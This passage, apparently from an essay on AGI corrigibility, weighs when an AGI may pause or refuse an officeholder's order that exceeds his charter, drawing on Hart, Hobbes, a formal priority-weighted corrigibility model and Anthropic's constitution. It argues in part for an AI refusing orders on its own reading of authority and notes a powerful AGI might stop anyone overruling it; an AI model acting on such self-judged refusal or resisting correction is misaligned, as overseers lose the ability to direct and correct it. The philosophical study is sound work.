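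When an officeholder exceeds his powers, delay in carrying out his orders can be very valuable because it gives a body with the proper authority time to act. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, the members who had managed to get inside voted 190 to 0 to demand its end. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

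Designers should still not want an AGI that obeys slowly whenever it disapproves, since nobody could easily tell a moral objection from a fault or sabotage. The AGI should pause openly, with a stated reason and a deadline. Otherwise it could obstruct Ben by referring every order he gave to the panel. While the panel considered the flood, the AGI could suggest copying the data to another of the company's buildings, which would protect the data without sending it abroad. Orders to stop or shut down would take effect at once, and the panel could review them afterwards.

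### Who checks the panel

Ben might reply that the panel has no authority in an emergency. If the panel rejects his argument, it is judging the extent of its own powers, just as he was. A third body could decide instead, but somebody could question its authority too. Thomas Hobbes used this regress in *Leviathan* (1651) to argue against placing a sovereign under the law. A judge with power over the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to judge him, and so on.

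Courts stop the regress without accepting Hobbes's conclusion. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart compares a final court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling stands even when he is wrong, but he is supposed to apply a rule that the players also know. If the score were simply whatever he said it was, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Players can tolerate occasional mistakes, but if the scorer kept ignoring the rule, at some point they would no longer be playing the original game.

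The AGI could likewise accept a ruling as binding while believing it was mistaken. This would be enough for most disputes, but not if Ben filled the panel with friends who approved everything he did. The AGI would then have to judge whether officials still accepted the panel's authority, which is again a question about the rule of recognition. It also has to use judgement before it refers an order, because it must first notice that something may be wrong with it. Referral therefore leaves the AGI with fewer and narrower judgements to make, but can't remove them all.

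The charter also has to name the second body before a dispute begins. As Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed in August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, according to later press reports. His caution may have been wise, but no law gave him a veto over the president. An AGI that accepted any sensible official as a second body would be easy to capture.

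### Ranking deference first

Some accounts of corrigibility leave almost no room for refusal. Potham and Harms want a system's one overriding goal to be empowering its principal. In one of their training stories, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, which they mark as a failure. In another, the agent reasons that ignoring even a trivial order to draw cats would weaken the principal's power to correct it. When their agent stops for advice, it asks the principal, so if Ben is the principal, the AGI would ask Ben whether he may send the data.

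A mathematical version comes from Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has five values in strict order of priority: deference, keeping its off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and its task. In the simplest version it can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human, who either lets it act or switches it off. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and each of the other choices scores −1. The agent multiplies its score on each value by a weight, α₁ to α₅, and maximises the total. One condition on the weights is equivalent to

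2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2*B*α₅

where *B* is the largest value, positive or negative, that the task can have. The left side is what the agent loses by not waiting, because its deference score falls by two points. The right side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and its task combined. If the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and *B* is 1, bypassing the human costs 14 and gains at most 13, so the agent waits.

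Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average, or do good and still resist shutdown. The guarantee that an agent does no net harm assumes that shutting it down is not harmful on average and that the human is vigilant, switching it off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown. A chair who wanted a forbidden transfer for his own purposes would break the second assumption, because he would let the transfer go ahead.

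This game has only one human, so the question of whose approval counts doesn't arise. A designer could try to add a sixth value, respect for the charter, but choosing where to rank it would bring back the original dilemma. If the new value ranked below deference to Ben, he could always override the charter, and if it ranked above, the AGI's reading of the charter would always override him.

Supporters of putting deference first can reply that an AGI free to question whether an order really belongs to the office can refuse any order it dislikes on those grounds. The more capable it is, the more convincing its arguments will be. A soldier who wrongly refuses an order faces a court-martial, but a powerful AGI might be able to stop anyone from overruling it. An abusive chair is dangerous too, but the board can dismiss him and a court can imprison him.

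On the other hand, if the charter gives Ben no power to order the transfer, his order isn't the board's, and an AGI that declines it hasn't disobeyed its overseer. If the AGI was working for Ben, the people who would normally dismiss or prosecute him might also be unable to. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. An AGI that did all of these people's work and never refused would remove that check.

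The disagreement is smaller if designers settle whose approval counts before they rank deference first. "The human" in Nayebi's game doesn't have to be one person. It could be any five board members for a transfer abroad, Ben alone for routine work, and the panel for a disputed order. The AGI would still have to read the charter to know which approval it needed, but if it misread the charter, it would usually wait for the wrong people rather than decide for itself.

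The AGI could refuse an order and still leave people able to correct it by refusing openly, without sabotage or resistance to shutdown. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when those directing a model disagree about safety. If the model has strong evidence that someone is bypassing those processes, it is supposed to stop helping and become passive.

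Passivity limits the damage from a mistaken refusal, but it also gives an attacker a way to disable the AGI. Someone who wanted the flood to destroy the data would only have to make Ben's order look like part of a coup.
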